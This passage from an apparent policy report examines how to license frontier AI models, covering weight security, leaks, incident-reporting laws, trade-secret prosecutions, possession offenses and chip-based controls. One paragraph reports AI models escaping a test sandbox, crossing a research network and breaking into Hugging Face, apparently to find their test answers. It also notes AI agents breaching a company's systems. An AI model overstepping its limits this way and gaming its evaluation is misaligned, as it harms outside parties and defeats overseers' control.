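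Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so the concession covers Anthropic's strongest models of both years. The part about insiders also fits a rating slightly under SL3, which is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, because Anthropic may be able to stop a disgruntled engineer but not a trained spy in the same job.

On these ratings, a license that required SL3 would have been within reach of both companies at the end of 2026, perhaps after some months of work, but one that required SL4 would have stopped both from training. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

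### Known leaks and near misses

In 2024, RAND counted one frontier model, and arguably a second, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered. The first was Meta's LLaMA, in March 2023. Meta had been giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted them online for anyone to download. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. An employee of a customer with early access had released a compressed copy of an older model, so it is debatable whether it counts as a frontier model, though its performance was close to GPT-4's.

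In both the Meta and Mistral leaks, the weights got out through people the company had deliberately given copies, without a break-in at the developer. Inspecting the companies' own data centers would have missed the problem.

The 2026 incidents were different, and no one has reported stolen weights in any of them. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetches software and moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers to their test.

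Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Hugging Face had noticed and stopped the attack before OpenAI connected it to its tests. A thief might have used a similar path out of the research network, and OpenAI might not have noticed any sooner.

In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. The same month, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's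 Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty program, which Cathedral disputes.

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but such a theft could have gone undetected or undisclosed. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

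The absence of reported thefts is good evidence against another open leak like LLaMA's, but very poor evidence against a quiet theft by a government. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent belief that a state has stolen a frontier model, and thinks the public would have had a 10 percent chance of learning of such a theft by now. Hearing nothing should lower the 30 percent only to about 28. If the analyst instead starts with a 30 percent belief that somebody has posted the weights openly, which people would notice perhaps 95 percent of the time, hearing nothing should lower the 30 percent to about 2.

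A company's silence is weak evidence that its models have never escaped containment. KQED points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed such escapes, and that this doesn't mean none happened at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

### Whether a regulator would learn of a theft

Laws that already bind named developers include some elements of a security condition, but no power to refuse permission. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a plan that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. Developers choose how strong the protection is, and nobody inspects it before training. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to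 a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law instead requires developers only to describe how they use third parties.

The reporting duty is weak because it excludes thefts that have not yet caused harm. Taking a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury," and the developer then has 15 days from discovery to report it. A 24-hour deadline applies to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a dangerous theft that has hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident. The law would also cover a billion-dollar cyberattack carried out with the stolen model, but by then the state would probably already know about the attack.

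New York passed a better rule but later replaced it. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required developers to report theft of weights or unauthorized access to them within 72 hours if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It also called for reasonable protection against "sophisticated actors." The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes. The replacement, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's condition that such an incident must be reported only if someone dies or is injured.

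Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that this is the version that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It adds that a new state office can write further reporting rules, so New York could perhaps restore some of what it cut. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final act does not require third-party audits either.

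The European Union comes closest to a usable rule. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code gives them one way to comply, though they can decline it and show compliance in another way. Under the code's safety chapter, a company that signs must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for states (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, even if nobody has been hurt. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models and to order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

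Suppose thieves copy Tarn's weights on March 1, 2027, Tarn finds out on June 1, and nobody has been hurt.

| Rule | Latest date for Tarn's report |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | June 4, if the theft clearly raises the risk of critical harm |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | None required |
| EU code, if Tarn has signed | June 6 |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | June 4 |

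All of these deadlines start at discovery, so none of them shortens the three months from March to June. A regulator who wants to know sooner has to look for thefts or make Tarn look, and for that, continued checks matter more than deadlines. For a short time, the US government at least knew what protections to ask about. Wasil and colleagues describe how President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to report their security measures and who possessed the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

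### The emergency that starts with stolen weights

Wasil and colleagues wrote a scenario to see what the US government could do about such a theft. An American developer has a model that can do much of its own AI research, and plans to pause for some months because the safeguards aren't ready. A foreign power steals the weights first, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build stronger systems. It then either loses control of those systems or uses them to attack other countries.

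The company in the scenario limits access to the weights to a moderate number of researchers and executives, runs an insider-threat program and sometimes hires outsiders to test its defenses, but these measures aren't enough against a state. The study relies on an imagined case and its authors' reasoning, so it can't show how likely any of this is. However, its description of company security in 2024 is close to the one in the December 2026 assessments.

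The paper identifies few options once the weights have been stolen. Nobody can recall them, and the government may need the cooperation of everyone who has a copy. Detecting a theft afterwards is easier than detecting the plan beforehand, but much less useful. The paper therefore focuses mainly on prevention. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that a foreign power knows about the model and wants it. If they found any, the government could lock down the data center, put diplomatic pressure on the suspected attacker, or disrupt its hackers before they act. For the most dangerous systems, the paper suggests moving the research into a secure national laboratory.

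A licensing regime gives officials a current list of the sites that hold a frontier model's weights, along with inspectors who know those sites. This would save time when a warning comes in, but licensing can't reveal what a foreign spy agency is planning.

### Certifying security that can't stop a state

The obvious objection to a security condition is that no company can get a license that requires protection against the best state hackers. But if the license requires less, the government certifies as secure a model that China may be able to steal, and officials and the public may relax when they shouldn't.

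The usual reply is that SL3 still keeps out the weaker attackers, who are much more numerous. It guards against theft by two of the four kinds of unlicensed holder, the domestic insider and the criminal group. This also makes it harder for a foreign company to buy a copy from one of them instead of breaking in itself. The reply seems right, though limited. The false comfort comes partly from wording, and a license could state which attackers the inspectors think the developer can stop and which they don't.

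But if theft by a state is the main danger, a truthful label doesn't reduce it. The regulator then has to tie the required security level to the model's capabilities. It might accept SL3 for a model that would give a rival government little it doesn't already have, and refuse permission for a much stronger one until the developer reaches SL4 or better. Wasil and colleagues similarly recommend that the government ensure protections are in place before companies build sufficiently capable systems. Companies would object that foreign competitors will keep training in the meantime. That is a real drawback, but losing six months of a lead to improve security is better than risking a theft that can eliminate the whole lead at once.

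Making a state work harder also has some value. The leading state groups can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, and SL4 is meant to stop most of those. A government that still wanted the weights would have to use one of its few top-priority operations and accept the expense and risk of exposure. It might well do so for a model that many people expect to matter in war and in the economy.

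## Laws against holding or using stolen weights

An engineer who copies Tarn's weights and stays in California has probably broken several American laws, although Congress wrote none of them with AI models in mind. Another California company that knowingly buys the copy has probably broken at least one. These laws apply whether or not developers need a license, so a new offense of holding weights without a license is worth creating only if it covers people or situations that existing laws don't cover.

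### What existing law covers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by entering a computer without authorization or by entering parts of it that are off limits. The maximum sentence for a first offense is generally five years if the intruder acted for profit or the information is worth more than $5,000. A criminal group that breaks into Tarn's servers and copies the weights clearly violates this law.

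An engineer whose job includes reading the weights file might not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by copying it to sell. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court decided that this didn't violate the Act, because his job gave him access to the database, regardless of his motive. The engineer could make the same argument. Tarn therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to keep most staff from accessing the file.

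The Act also covers only the break-in. A rival company that buys the weights from the criminal group a year later hasn't entered any of Tarn's computers, so prosecutors would have to show that it had a part in the theft.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers anyone who steals or copies a trade secret, and also anyone who "receives, buys, or possesses" one knowing that it was stolen (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). Weights fit the Code's definition of a trade secret well, since it includes technical information in any form, tangible or not, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't have it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), courts have accepted measures such as locked rooms, guards, confidentiality agreements and limits on who may see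 the information. A company could easily meet that standard without reaching RAND's SL3.

Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant acted knowingly, intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. They must also prove that the secret relates to a product or service used or intended for use in interstate or foreign commerce.

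The Economic Espionage Act's commerce requirement was narrower when a federal court convicted Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who took trading software from Goldman Sachs. According to the law firm Willkie's *Another Decision in Goldman Code Theft Case* (2018), an appeals court reversed the conviction because the code was not sufficiently related to a product that Goldman put on the market. The court also held that the National Stolen Property Act, an older law about moving stolen goods, doesn't cover "purely intangible property." Congress widened the Economic Espionage Act in 2012, and its current wording should cover a checkpoint from Tarn's unfinished training run, since Tarn intends to sell access to the model. The National Stolen Property Act may still treat an engineer who walks out with Tarn's hard drive differently from one who uploads the same file.

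The requirement of economic benefit leaves a more serious gap for AI. The Congressional Research Service quotes Justice Department guidance that people cannot be prosecuted for trade-secret theft unless they intended someone to gain economically. Fraudsters and business rivals intend this, but a group that wants the model's help with building a weapon, or a hobbyist who keeps a copy out of curiosity, may not.

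The Act's other offense, economic espionage, applies when the defendant intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a person or body acting for one. A foreign company counts only if a government substantially owns, controls or directs it. The benefit can be strategic or tactical rather than economic.

An individual can get up to 10 years in prison for trade-secret theft and 15 for economic espionage. For an organization, the maximum fine rises to three times the value of the secret to that organization, including the research costs it avoided. If a rival bought Tarn's weights and saved $2 billion in training and research, the maximum would be $6 billion, equal to more than 16 years of the FRONTIER Act's top daily fine for a single reporting violation.

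Tarn can also sue. Civil trade-secret law covers people who had "reason to know" that someone acquired the secret improperly, so a buyer who avoided asking questions could be liable. It also covers a recipient who learns the truth later and keeps using the secret. If a hosting company innocently stores the weights for a customer, a letter from Tarn saying they were stolen may be enough to expose it to liability. A court can order the holder to stop, award damages, and add up to twice that amount for willful and malicious conduct. The same law allows reverse engineering, which a company accused of distillation would probably cite in its defense.

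| Law | Main things to prove | Maximum prison term | Someone who receives a copy later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorized access to a computer, and information obtained from it | Generally 5 years for a theft of this value | Not covered without a part in the break-in |
| Trade-secret theft | A protected secret, knowledge of the theft, intended economic benefit, expected harm to the owner | 10 years | Covered |
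| Economic espionage | A protected secret, knowledge of the theft, intended or known benefit to a foreign government | 15 years | Covered |
| Civil trade-secret law | A protected secret, and knowledge or reason to know of its improper source | None | Covered, including after a warning |

### What it took to convict Linwei Ding

The best recent test of these laws is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he began taking confidential files in 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. The files contained thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. They did not include weights, but a case against an insider who stole weights would probably look similar.

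A jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. It reached its verdict in only three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

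Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. He also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The prison term was light compared with the maximum of ten years on each count, but longer than the zero to six months recommended by the sentencing guidelines, which the judge considered too little, as Rosen (2026) reports in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*. A theft of finished weights might bring a much longer sentence if the court valued them at hundreds of millions of dollars. Still, Ding's sentence is a reason to be less confident that the ten-year maximum deters insiders.

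The government had unusual advantages in this case. It knew who the suspect was and could bring him before a court in San Francisco. It also had Google's cooperation. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the company detected the copying, reported it and testified. Even so, more than four years passed between the first thefts and the sentence, and Ding is appealing. A stolen AI model could be obsolete by then, or its holder could have done the damage long before.

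Prosecutors could prove what Ding took from Google much more easily than whom he meant to help. The same would be true of stolen weights, because a server log can show that a file went to a private account but not that a foreign government wanted it. The US government has turned partly to sanctions to deal with recipients abroad. In October 2026, it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

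An older case shows how the law treats someone who sells stolen code without having taken part in the original theft. In February 2004, parts of the source code for two versions of Windows appeared on the internet. William Genovese, a 27-year-old in Connecticut, found a copy and offered it for sale on his website, calling it "jacked." A Microsoft investigator sent him $20 and got access to the code (Quimbee, *United States v. Genovese*). Federal prosecutors then charged him with a trade-secret offense. Genovese complained to a reporter that they had picked on him because they couldn't find the original thieves (Poulsen, 2004).

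Genovese asked the court to dismiss the charge, arguing in part that the law was too vague to apply to code already online. The judge refused in a 2005 *Memorandum and Order*. The evidence, including Genovese's own advertisement, indicated that he understood the code was not generally known.

The government could therefore go after someone who resold Tarn's weights in the first days after a leak, even if it never found the thief. This probably stops working once the weights have spread widely, because information that everybody in the industry has downloaded is no longer secret. Trade-secret law then gives the owner little help against the next person who downloads it. By that point, some of the people holding the weights may be those a licensing law was supposed to keep away from the model.

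### A license to possess

A licensing requirement for possession would forbid anyone to keep the weights of certain models without government permission, regardless of whether they made, stole or bought them. It would apply whether or not the weights were secret.

The pathogen rules that Anderljung and colleagues cite came to cover possession only after two incidents. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail using a false letterhead. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on shipping dangerous pathogens. Congress extended the controls to possession after somebody mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people.

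A laboratory that registers under the resulting Federal Select Agent Program tells the government which agents it will keep, which rooms it will keep them in, and who will have access. The FBI checks each of those people against criminal, immigration and other records, and the law bars some groups, such as people under indictment for a serious crime. Inspectors visit the laboratory before and after it registers. The laboratory needs approval before sending a sample elsewhere, which lets officials confirm that the recipient is also registered. It must report any theft or loss immediately.

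Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration carries up to five years in prison. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the holder stole it, hoped to make money from it or planned to hurt anyone.

Under the same design, Tarn would need a license, and so would the cloud company that stores its weights and the bank that runs its own copy. Each would have to list its copies and the people who can read them. Tarn couldn't deliver the weights to the bank until the regulator had confirmed the bank's license.

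Pathogens are a fair comparison because bacteria can also be copied. A scientist can take a few drops from a vial and grow more, and the vial will look much the same. But a ban on possession would be harder to enforce for weights in almost every important respect.

| | Pathogen sample | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Takes skill, equipment and time, and a culture can die or change | Takes minutes, and every copy is exact |
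| Moving it | Someone has to carry or mail it, usually with care to keep it alive | Anyone with a good connection can send it abroad |
| Detecting a holder | Hard, though growing and handling it safely takes a laboratory | Hard while the file is in storage; running a large model takes many chips |
| Recovery | Officials can destroy a sample, but may miss others grown from it | Officials can erase a drive, but can't show that it held the only copy |

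The number of holders also matters. Only a few hundred laboratories and other organizations register under the pathogen program, and most had good reasons to cooperate with the government before the program existed. Licensed holders of unreleased frontier weights would probably be a similarly small group, but people who have downloaded open-weight models would be a larger one.

### Open weights and people who didn't know

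A rule that covered every copy of every model above 10²⁶ operations would criminalize students and companies that downloaded a published model of that size. The simplest solution is to exempt models whose developers chose to publish them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released itself, would be legal to keep, but weights that a thief posted online would not. If a published model turned out to be extremely dangerous, the exemption would let people keep their copies, but no realistic amount of enforcement would eliminate the copies already downloaded.

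Some people would also receive stolen weights without knowing it. A file can have a misleading name, and a thief can claim to have trained the model. A fair law would punish only those who know what they have, or who keep it after a credible warning. Under the pathogen rules, a hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample doesn't need to be registered, but it must report the finding and generally hand over or destroy the sample within seven days. Someone who discovered Tarn's weights on a company server could similarly have a week to report and delete them. Officials would mostly have to trust that the person had deleted them.

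Congress should also make it a crime to possess stolen weights, rather than to fail to register them. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't convict a man for failing to register an illegal gun, because registering would have meant confessing to a crime. A thief charged with failing to register stolen weights could raise the same defense.

### Free speech

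People who want to publish or keep weights might argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech stops the government from licensing them at all. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the most relevant analysis, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, but probably not the weights.

Mark and Scher start from *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a license requirement for exporting encryption software. The courts treated readable source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher argue that weights are like object code. They say engineers discuss training algorithms and write them in a language people can read, but nobody communicates by discussing trillions of individual parameters.

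Critics reply that a language model's function is to produce expression, so nobody can cleanly separate its working parts from its expressive ones. Mark and Scher partly agree. They think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person creates with a model, as an amplified form of that person's own speech. Someone who writes political essays with a model on a home computer could therefore challenge a broad possession law by arguing that taking the model away restricts those essays. The argument is much weaker for a thief, who has no right to write them with stolen property. Genovese also challenged the trade-secret law on free-speech grounds, and the judge rejected the challenge.

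Mark and Scher expect a licensing rule to survive even if courts treat weights as speech. Courts presume that a direct ban on publishing something is unconstitutional, and accept one only when there is a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They are more tolerant of a permit system with clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court. Mark and Scher see licenses for training and release as permits of this kind. They expect more difficulty from administrative law, because an agency couldn't stretch its existing powers to cover licensing, so Congress would have to pass a new statute, and because agency procedures may be too slow for AI.

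This seems right for unreleased weights, with two reservations. The paper acknowledges that *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, so they could reject the comparison with object code. The paper also covers rules about training and releasing models, not rules about keeping them. A possession law limited to unpublished models is fairly close to what it analyzes, but a law requiring people to delete models they had lawfully downloaded would be a much harder case.

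### The evidence from Cobalt Strike

No country has tried licensing the possession of weights, so the best evidence comes from other restricted software. Security testers use a program called Cobalt Strike to imitate attacks on their clients' networks. Its maker, Fortra, screens buyers, but criminals have used pirated copies for years, especially in ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. Microsoft linked these copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on health-care organizations in more than 19 countries.

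In March 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health-care organizations share warnings about cyberattacks, won an order from a federal court in New York against defendants whose real names they didn't know. The order let them work with internet providers to cut off the servers that the pirated copies used. It relied partly on copyright in the software. Copyright may not protect model weights, because no human author writes them, so Tarn might have to base a similar case on trade-secret law.

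Police followed in June 2024 with a week-long operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency and coordinated by Europol. They reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers had taken down 593 of them (86 percent) by the end of the week. In March 2025, Fortra said that the number of unauthorized copies seen in use had fallen by 80 percent over two years.

This is an impressive result against anonymous criminals in many countries, and it's the strongest evidence that enforcement against unlicensed copies can work. Fortra has an interest in reporting success, and some attackers probably switched to other tools, but even a fall half as large would be worth having. The bigger limitation is that Fortra's figures don't include pirated copies sitting unused on criminals' laptops, and nobody recovered the copies.

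The method worked because Cobalt Strike relies on a server that the attacker controls. The attacker plants a small program on the victim's computer, and the program contacts that server. The server has to be reachable over the internet and often answers in a recognizable way, so researchers can scan for such servers and report their addresses to the companies that host them.

The criminal group can avoid exposing a stolen model like this by running it on machines that accept no connections from outside and copying the answers wherever it needs them. A victim who receives a fraudulent email written by Tarn's model sees only the email. If the group uses the model to plan a break-in, the victim may find the server used in the attack while the model runs somewhere else.

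The group would be easier to find if it sold access to the model, because customers need an address to connect to. Tarn's staff could buy access and compare the answers with their own model's, much as Microsoft's investigator bought the Windows code from Genovese. So the Cobalt Strike approach might work quite well against a black market in stolen models, but it would do little against a group or government that kept its copy private.

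### What a possession offense would add

Suppose police search the home of Tarn's former engineer for some other reason and find the weights on a drive. He says that he took them home to finish some work and never planned to sell them. Under the Economic Espionage Act, prosecutors would have to prove that he meant someone to gain from the copy and knew that this would harm Tarn. Under a possession offense, they would have to prove only that he knew what was on the drive and had no license. A possession offense would make even more difference in a case against a group that wanted the model for violence rather than money, or against someone who downloaded the weights after a leak had ended their secrecy.

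The offense would also give honest companies a reason to check what they are handling. At present a hosting company can store a customer's files without finding out what they are, and it is liable mainly if it knows, or should know, that they are stolen. If keeping frontier weights required a license, the company would need one to store them and would have to check that its customer had one too. Websites that share models could refuse an upload without waiting for Tarn to prove a theft. A thief could evade some of these checks by encrypting the file so that the host couldn't see what it contained. But anyone who wanted to run the model on the host's machines would have to decrypt it there.

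A new offense would make similar cases easier to win, but neither change would help police decide whose home to search. Ding was caught because Google noticed his copying, and Genovese because he advertised what he was selling.

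## Finding an unlicensed holder through chips and cloud services

Investigators who don't know whose home to search could look for the hardware instead. Weights on a drive do nothing until somebody loads them onto specialized chips. A few companies make those chips, most of which end up in large data centers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips are physical objects that an owner can withhold, unlike data and algorithms, which people can copy around the world. They cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules about them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

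### The hardware a thief needs

Suppose Tarn's model has one trillion parameters and stores each in one byte, so that it fills 1,000 gigabytes (GB). To run at a useful speed, the whole model has to fit in the chips' own fast memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, enough to hold the model with 128 GB to spare.

The server needs that spare memory to store intermediate results for every word fragment in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. If these take 100 kilobytes per fragment, 128 GB is enough for ten very long conversations of 128,000 fragments each, though the software also uses some of that memory. One server would therefore be able to serve a small, patient group but not a business. Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in 2025, is almost exactly the same size as this model, and Moonshot's deployment guide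 gives 16 H200-class chips as the smallest setup for inputs that long.

The newer Kimi K3 takes up 1,560 GB, which is too much for one H200 server. Two H200 servers hold 2,256 GB, which leaves about 700 GB free. Nvidia's later B300 has 288 GB per chip, so a single server with eight B300s can hold K3. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, presumably to run the model fast and serve many users at once, which a thief may not care about.

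A thief needs between 8 and 64 chips. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost $210,000 to $1.7 million a year. A successful ransomware group could easily afford this, and an engineer with savings could afford a few weeks.

### What a report on large clusters would show

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on large computing clusters as well as large training runs. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center. An H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a server with eight of them reaches 8 × 10¹⁵. The threshold is 12,500 times higher, and a thousand such servers would reach only 8 percent of it.

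The result depends somewhat on the chip and on the number precision the regulator uses to measure speed. An H200 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which would put the thousand servers at 16 percent of the threshold. A server with eight B300s reaches roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 8 bits, so about 2,800 of them would cross the threshold. A single server of either type would still fall far below it, so the regulator would not see it.

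The threshold makes sense for training, because a cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second, working at 40 percent of its maximum, would perform the 10²⁶ operations of a frontier training run in 29 days. But Tarn's cluster of 20,000 chips reaches only a fifth of the threshold, so it would have gone unreported, even though Tarn would have had to report its training run under the order's separate rule for models.

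The table below assumes that an eight-chip server produces 5,000 word fragments a second across all its users. It also assumes that each member of the public uses 20,000 fragments a day, that public demand in the busiest hour is three times the average, and that an AI agent produces 50 fragments a second continuously.

| Use of the model | H200-class chips | Share of the 10²⁰ threshold |
|---|---|---|
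| A small group runs Tarn's model | 8 | 0.008% |
| Someone runs Kimi K3 on the recommended minimum | 64 | 0.064% |
| A company serves a million people | About 1,100 | 1.1% |
| A company serves ten million people | About 11,000 | 11% |
| A government runs 100,000 agents | 8,000 | 8% |
| A government runs 1.25 million agents | 100,000 | 100% |

These numbers are rough, and a different model could easily change them by a factor of five. They still suggest that the 2023 threshold would have missed nearly every use of a stolen copy, including some very large ones. A regulator would need a threshold about a hundred times lower to detect a holder with a million users.

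A holder can easily hide a small amount of further training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on a billion fragments takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations. At the useful speed of Tarn's chips, 64 of them would finish in under three days. That is probably more than enough training to adapt the model for fraud. Making the model much stronger would take far more. A further 10²⁵ operations would take the same 64 chips about 12 years, so the holder would need thousands of chips and would become visible to a regulator with a sensible threshold.

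Lowering the threshold to 64 chips would catch more thieves, but it would also require many universities, hospitals and start-ups to report their chips. *Certified Safe* treats unsanctioned deployment as a deep enforcement problem, and its urgent recommendations include better ways to track and detect computing use. Until those exist, asking the companies that rent out chips seems a better way to find small users than asking everyone who owns them.

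### Data-center licenses and know-your-customer rules

A data-center license, like the one Smith imagines for Microsoft, would require the owner of a large facility to tell the government how many chips it has and to keep records of who uses them. Inspectors could check those records against the machines. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, set a partial precedent with *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which let trusted data centers in certain countries apply for advance approval to receive advanced chips.

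Such a license works against a firm that hosts a stolen model in its own big facility, because an unlicensed building full of chips is hard to hide, but it doesn't work against a thief with a single server. A server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which a small office with good cooling could supply without the power company asking about it.

Most thieves would probably rent chips from a cloud provider. A know-your-customer rule would require the provider to verify a customer's identity before renting chips to them, much as a bank does before opening an account. If the customer is a company, the check should include finding out who owns it. The provider would then keep the records and report certain customers to the government.

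These records show who rented the chips, but usually not what ran on them. A stolen model and a lawful one look much alike to a cloud company that sees only chips, hours and network traffic. Some recent chips can also hide a customer's data from the company that owns the machine, a feature that banks have legitimate reasons to want. The records are more useful once investigators have a suspect or a date. If Tarn discovers that someone copied its weights on March 1, investigators could ask cloud companies for a list of new customers who rented eight or more large-memory chips in the following weeks. Finding the engineer or the engineer's company on the list would give them a lead.

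A criminal group would rent cloud computing under a stolen identity, through a front company, or from a hacked account whose owner pays the bill. Identity checks help by making this slower and riskier, but criminals still open bank accounts despite decades of such checks.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered Tarn's engineer, who isn't a foreign customer, or anyone who ran a stolen model without training it. The identity checks were based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, but the training reports were based on the Biden order that Trump later revoked. The department appears never to have issued a final rule.

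Some know-your-customer duties have since come in through export licenses. Under a rule in effect since January 15, 2026, officials review exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the parties must have know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards, among other conditions. The rule does not affect an engineer who rents eight chips from a provider in Virginia.

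### Chips that work only with a permit

A regulator could go further and require chips to stop working unless their operator keeps getting permission. O'Gara and colleagues call this "offline licensing." This license is a small digital file for one chip, called a permit here to distinguish it from the government license that Tarn needs.

The manufacturer gives every chip an ID number that nobody can change. It also stores a public key on the chip, which lets the chip check who signed a file. The permit issuer keeps the matching private key secret, and only that key can produce a valid signature. When an operator wants to use the chip, the issuer writes and signs a permit that identifies the chip, has a serial number and states how much work the chip may do. The chip can check the signature without contacting anyone, so the system could work in a data center cut off from the internet.

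A meter on the chip could measure its work by counting arithmetic operations, energy used or data moved to memory, but a 2024 design by James Petrie, one of the paper's coauthors, counts clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a chip works. Cycles are easy to track and follow the amount of AI training fairly closely. A chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second uses about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ in 30 days, so a permit for that many cycles would last a month of constant use. The chip then shuts down or slows down until the operator gets another permit. Smaller allowances would let the issuer cut off a suspect sooner, but every operator would have to renew more often.

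An operator might try to forge a permit, copy one to another chip, or reuse an old one. The signature prevents forgery, and the chip's ID number prevents copying. O'Gara and colleagues suggest preventing reuse by having the chip reject any permit with a serial number lower than the last one it accepted. The chip would also have to reject a permit with the same number, or the operator could keep reloading the current one.

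The harder attacks are physical. An operator who owns the chip can open it and might stop the meter, bypass the part that slows the chip down, or interfere while the power is off. The microscopes and ion beams used for this are getting cheaper. Most defenses against tampering were designed for small, low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so any sealed case around it also has to let out a lot of heat. A spy agency that stole the issuer's private key could also write permits for every chip that trusts that key.

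A sealed case might also react when nobody has touched it. If one chip in 10,000 raised a false alarm each month, Tarn's 20,000-chip cluster would have about two shutdowns a month, each of which could interrupt training.

Parts of the system already exist. Personal computers check signatures on their basic software before starting, and Intel has sold licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. But O'Gara and colleagues say research on permits for AI chips is at an early stage, and they expect that major changes to a chip's design could take several years to reach production. A law passed in 2027 should therefore not rely on permits in 2028.

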